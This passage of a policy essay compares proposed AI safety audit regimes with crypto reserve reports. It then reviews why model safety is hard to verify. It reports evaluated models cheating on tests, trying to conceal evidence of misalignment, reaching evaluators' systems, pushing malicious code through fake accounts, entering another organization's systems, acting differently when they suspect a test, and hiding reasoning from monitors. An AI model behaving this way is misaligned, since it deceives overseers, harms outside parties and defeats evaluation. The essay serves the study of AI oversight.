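Each finding would specify the model version, safety settings and type of use it covers. If any of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reassessed it. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute got around them. Under this rule, a finding about the old safeguards would have been flagged or downgraded on the day of the change, and readers would have known that the institute had not properly tested the new ones.

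Auditors would check different parts of a company on different schedules. They might review its governance once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the behavior of its public systems continuously.

It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a finding. Most findings would lapse within days if every adjustment to a filter cancelled them, but if only a new model did, a company could remove a safeguard and keep its certificate. The paper says the field has no agreed threshold.

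### What the law requires so far

**European Union.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines from August 2026. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. That exception could leave many models without outside evaluation while qualified evaluators are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, and as of January 2026 Chinese developers had not signed.

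**California and New York.** California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to apply from January 2027, is broadly similar. According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out social harms. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favor of New York's law while asking for a federal one.

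These laws make it risky to publish a false safety claim, which discourages exaggerated advertising. They also give auditors something to check, since a company can be held to the framework it publishes, although the company still writes that framework itself.

**Licensed verifiers.** Some bills would reward audits instead of requiring them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a defense in court. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

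Licensing gives the state some control over who does the checking, but the reward for certification could still lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in lawsuits. A certificate that cut this by 80% would save it $40 million a year, whichever verifier issued it. If a strict verifier required $30 million of extra safeguards and a lenient one required $2 million, the developer would save $28 million by choosing the lenient one. The state could prevent this only by noticing which verifiers are lenient and revoking their licenses.

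Brundage and colleagues take no firm position on such shields for developers. They say the case for them is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. They think a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

**Congress.** In mid-September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the override could have removed the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

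Two weeks later the negotiations had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. One objection is enough to block such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

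Trump and the six companies signed their accord the same day. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The accord leaves room for later laws, but Stan noted that even the deadlines announced in December are voluntary.

By signing, all six companies supported outside audits in principle. Their support for binding rules is patchier, though Amodei has proposed principles for legislation.

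### One checklist for all the proposals

The reserve reports failed partly because the exchange controlled most of the engagement and nobody inspected the examiner. The table compares the AI regimes on the same six questions. It leaves out the Senate bills because none has passed and their terms could change.

| Question | AAL proposal | White House accord | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 813, as introduced |
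|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Common standards, and the auditor can widen it | The company, within broad topics | The Code and the company's risk assessment | The company | The verifier, under a plan the state approves |
| Who selects the examiner? | Mostly the company, from accredited auditors | The company | The company | The company, if it wants one | The company, from licensed verifiers |
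| Who pays? | Usually the company at AAL-1 and AAL-2, others from AAL-3 | Not stated, probably the company | Probably the company | The company, if anyone | Probably the company |
| Who may publish? | The company or auditor publishes a summary, with arbitration over redactions | Not stated; reports go to a board committee | The company reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see a summary | The company | The verifier reports to the state |
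| Who is liable? | Careless auditors can lose accreditation; careful ones get a safe harbor | Nobody, under the accord itself | The company can face fines under the AI Act | The company can face fines | Certified developers get a defense in court |
| Who checks the examiner? | A proposed overseer | Nobody | Nobody routinely | Nobody | The state, through licensing |

The AAL proposal does best, but it was written without needing agreement from companies or legislators. It would give the auditor much more say over scope and put someone in charge of checking audits. It is only modestly better than the others on auditor selection and payment until AAL-3.

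The accord does worst because the company controls or can negotiate almost everything. Its signatories could still improve on it without waiting for a law by naming an assurance level in the contracts they sign this month, letting the auditor widen the scope, and giving it the right to publish its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR already includes the right to publish.

The EU Code has the strongest legal backing for outside evaluation, but it regulates the company far more than the evaluator. A weak evaluation could satisfy it unless the AI Office looks closely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't try to create an audit system, so they score low partly because the questions are about audits.

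### Would audits become box-ticking?

If companies know the tests in advance, they may train their models to pass them. Standards can also take years to update, while AI models change within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the goals to stay fixed and the methods to change. Auditors would keep some tests private, attack safeguards the way a criminal might, and follow up on anything odd. They could also plant marked data in their tests to check later whether a company had trained on them.

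This would help, but it makes auditors harder to supervise. An overseer can check whether an auditor completed 50 required steps much more easily than whether it used good judgement, and an auditor that fears losing its accreditation may prefer to follow the 50 steps.

### Are there enough auditors?

In January 2026, specialist organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Apollo had about 15 to 20 employees, so the six people it is sending to OpenAI would have been roughly a third of its staff. Putting a team that size at all six signatories would take 36 people, and Apollo's team is looking at only one kind of risk.

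The paper proposes training academics, bringing in large professional firms and letting specialists work as subcontractors. According to the paper, the field could then provide broad coverage at the lower levels but not at the highest. The paper also warns that auditors may cut corners if demand grows too fast. The accord's 31 December deadline could have that effect, since it gave companies four weeks to find an auditor.

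### Could companies or politicians capture the system?

An overseer might come to serve the industry it supervises or the government that appoints its members. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a large role on its board, fund it from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. They prefer private auditors partly so that no single institution has too much power over AI.

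Shared control by several governments would be hard to arrange when the United States hasn't passed even a domestic audit law. The PCAOB's enforcement fell sharply after its chair left in 2025, and an overseer of AI auditors would be just as exposed to a change of leadership.

### Would audits protect the largest companies from competition?

The paper concedes that a small startup that cannot afford even a basic audit might not launch its product. The main protection for such startups is the definition of frontier AI, which covers only general-purpose systems less than a year behind the best. Regulators could also grant quick exemptions, and only the leading companies would have to aim for AAL-2.

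Time is probably a bigger obstacle for smaller developers than the fee, since a company that can build a nearly state-of-the-art model can usually find $600,000. A startup may have to take engineers off its product to answer an auditor's questions, while a large company can assign a team to do it. If every developer needs an audit before it can sell to a hospital or government, the few accredited auditors may also serve their biggest clients first. Reserving some of their capacity for smaller developers would address this more directly than lowering the standard.

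## Where does the comparison between reserves and AI safety break down?

The proposed AI Assurance Levels borrow a lot from accounting. But accountants developed their methods to check things like money in a bank, which is easy to count and doesn't change when someone counts it. Safety is harder to measure, and a model may behave differently because someone is testing it.

### Safety has no balance sheet

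An accountant determines whether an exchange is solvent by subtracting what it owes from what it owns. People can still disagree about the entries. For example, Mazars published two ratios for Binance, but readers could see that they differed only in how they treated loans to customers. Accounting standards also have rules for valuing loans and investments.

There are no accepted rules for deciding from test results whether a model is safe. Safety depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, who uses it and how well its safeguards work. Suppose model A could do more damage than model B, but monitors catch 99% of A's harmful attempts and only 90% of B's. To say which is safer, an evaluator would need to know how often each model attempts harm and how much damage a missed attempt would cause.

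Errors also grow faster in such an estimate than in a sum. An evaluator might estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the chance that a model attempts something harmful, the chance that monitors miss it and the chance that it succeeds. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of:

**3 × 3 × 3 = 27**

An estimate of 1 in 10,000 could then mean anything from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. By comparison, a 1% error in Binance's holdings would have moved its ratio by about one percentage point.

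Disputes about solvency also tend to end, because the exchange eventually either pays its customers or doesn't. A year without harm doesn't show that a model is safe, because the model may not have had the opportunity to cause any. UK AISI acknowledged in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

### When the model cheats

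A model's capabilities should be easier to measure than its safety, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 because the model cheated.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

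Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When METR instead counted cheating as failure, the interval was still wide, at 5 to 40 hours.

Cheating makes both low and high scores harder to interpret. A model that fails a task because it cheated might have been able to solve it honestly, so a low score doesn't show that it lacks a dangerous ability. If cheating goes unnoticed, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. A report of no cheating is only as reliable as the method used to detect it, and UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds. In one of its cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service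 to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

An AI model's behavior can make a safety test misleading even when everyone at the company is honest. A bank balance misleads an examiner only if someone arranges it, as Tether and Bitfinex did in 2017. The examiner can question that person, and a regulator can fine the company.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because it was fairly easy to see and OpenAI had caught and reported some of it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. A clean result from its successor could therefore mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem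 or that the new model was hiding it better. METR doesn't think anyone can tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

### When the model suspects a test

In a UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better as a result.

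cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates a model's ability to recognize a test from its tendency to act differently in one. Anthropic has tried to detect the second by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, its reviewers linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

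Suppose 80 of 100 models behave well in real use and always pass a test. The other 20 behave badly in real use but sometimes recognize the test and pass it.

| Share of badly behaved models that pass | Chance that a model that passed behaves well |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% |

Before the test, the chance was 80%. If nine in ten badly behaved models can pass, a clean result adds almost nothing.

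*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. Nobody knows which row of the table applies to that result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

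Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the situation in which the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation, so a model's suspicion weakens a clean result more than a bad one.

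Evaluators partly rely on a model's chain of thought to notice such reasoning, but the chain of thought is becoming less dependable. GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

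A surprise date, like the one Tether's law firm chose, helps less with a model that can recognize a test from its contents. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or look at records of what the model did in ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for the second approach. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behavior emerged only later, while staff were using it under monitoring. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but wants companies to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

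### Who can walk away?

Exchange customers can punish a company within hours by withdrawing their money, as many Binance customers did in December 2022. A run can also ruin a sound company, but the customers who decide to withdraw are the ones whose money is at risk.

People harmed by an AI system may not be customers of the company that developed it, so they can't protect themselves by closing an account. In the July test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of the software project into accepting its code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attack caused no real-world harm, but the maintainer had no part in the test and couldn't have avoided the attack by reading an evaluation and choosing a different AI company.

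Victims of an AI safety failure may learn of it much later than a depositor whose withdrawal fails, or not at all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the fourth case in which a Claude model had entered another organization's systems. It happened in January, but a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. It has notified everyone affected.

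Most of the risk from a model also falls on people other than its customers, so many customers will reasonably choose the more capable product over the safer one. AI companies therefore probably face weaker market pressure than exchanges did, and even exchanges published narrow reports.

### What AI evaluators do better

In some ways, AI evaluators already do better work than the firms that wrote reserve reports. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI itself.

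METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also studied staff surveys, staffing figures, computing power and performance data for released and unreleased models. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated that the models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

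METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without that help, rather than 2 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the speedup was between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so a year's progress at the old pace would now take about four to eleven months. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speedup might apply only to tasks that software can grade, and that members of METR's team disagreed among themselves.

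Unlike Mazars, METR could try several analyses, show that they gave different answers and say which explanation it thought most likely. METR was also more open about its limits. Mazars put its doubts about wallet labels in a footnote, while METR opened its report with a notice about Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made them to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers.

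METR's criticism of Anthropic's own risk reporting is better evidence of independence than its finding about speed, which Anthropic may not have minded. Anthropic's chief executive was already calling for the industry to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to investors who might like fast progress. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

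METR had published awkward findings about AI companies before. In May, it objected that Anthropic had based part of its risk case on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. No crypto exchange published anything comparable about itself through an accountant.

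METR's work still can't make up for the lack of a way to measure safety. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence and agreed that the risk was low, but the early warning threshold Anthropic had written left room for doubt about whether its models had crossed it.

### Does partial evaluation lead to binding rules or delay them?

Supporters of early, partial evaluation argue that evaluators and companies have to practice before anyone can write good rules. METR defended its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation on these grounds, calling it a useful way to try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

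There is good evidence that AI developers and evaluators are learning. METR had stronger publication rights under its October agreement with Anthropic than in its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to find an intrusion it had missed. The UK institute has strengthened its test environments since its July incident. If Congress had written detailed rules in 2024, it might well have required tests of finished models before release and missed problems that arise during training and internal use.

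Critics can point to Tether, which published one substitute after another for the audit it had promised. AI companies can similarly cite their evaluators when someone proposes a law, and many readers will assume the evaluators checked more than they did. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to abandon. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic first bypassed the institute when it released Mythos 5.1 in September.

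After years of voluntary reserve reports, Congress made reporting compulsory for stablecoin issuers but not for crypto exchanges. It's hard to say whether the voluntary reports helped or delayed legislation in either case, since Congress had many other reasons to act or not.

The case for practice is therefore better supported, but METR's main finding means that a long practice period is more dangerous. If AI companies now improve their models twice as fast, the models will improve as much during two years of pilots as they used to in four years. Accountants had decades to develop their standards before Congress created the PCAOB.

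Partial evaluation is less likely to delay rules if it shows lawmakers what evidence they lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for giving METR access and endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could start with METR's table of redacted evidence.
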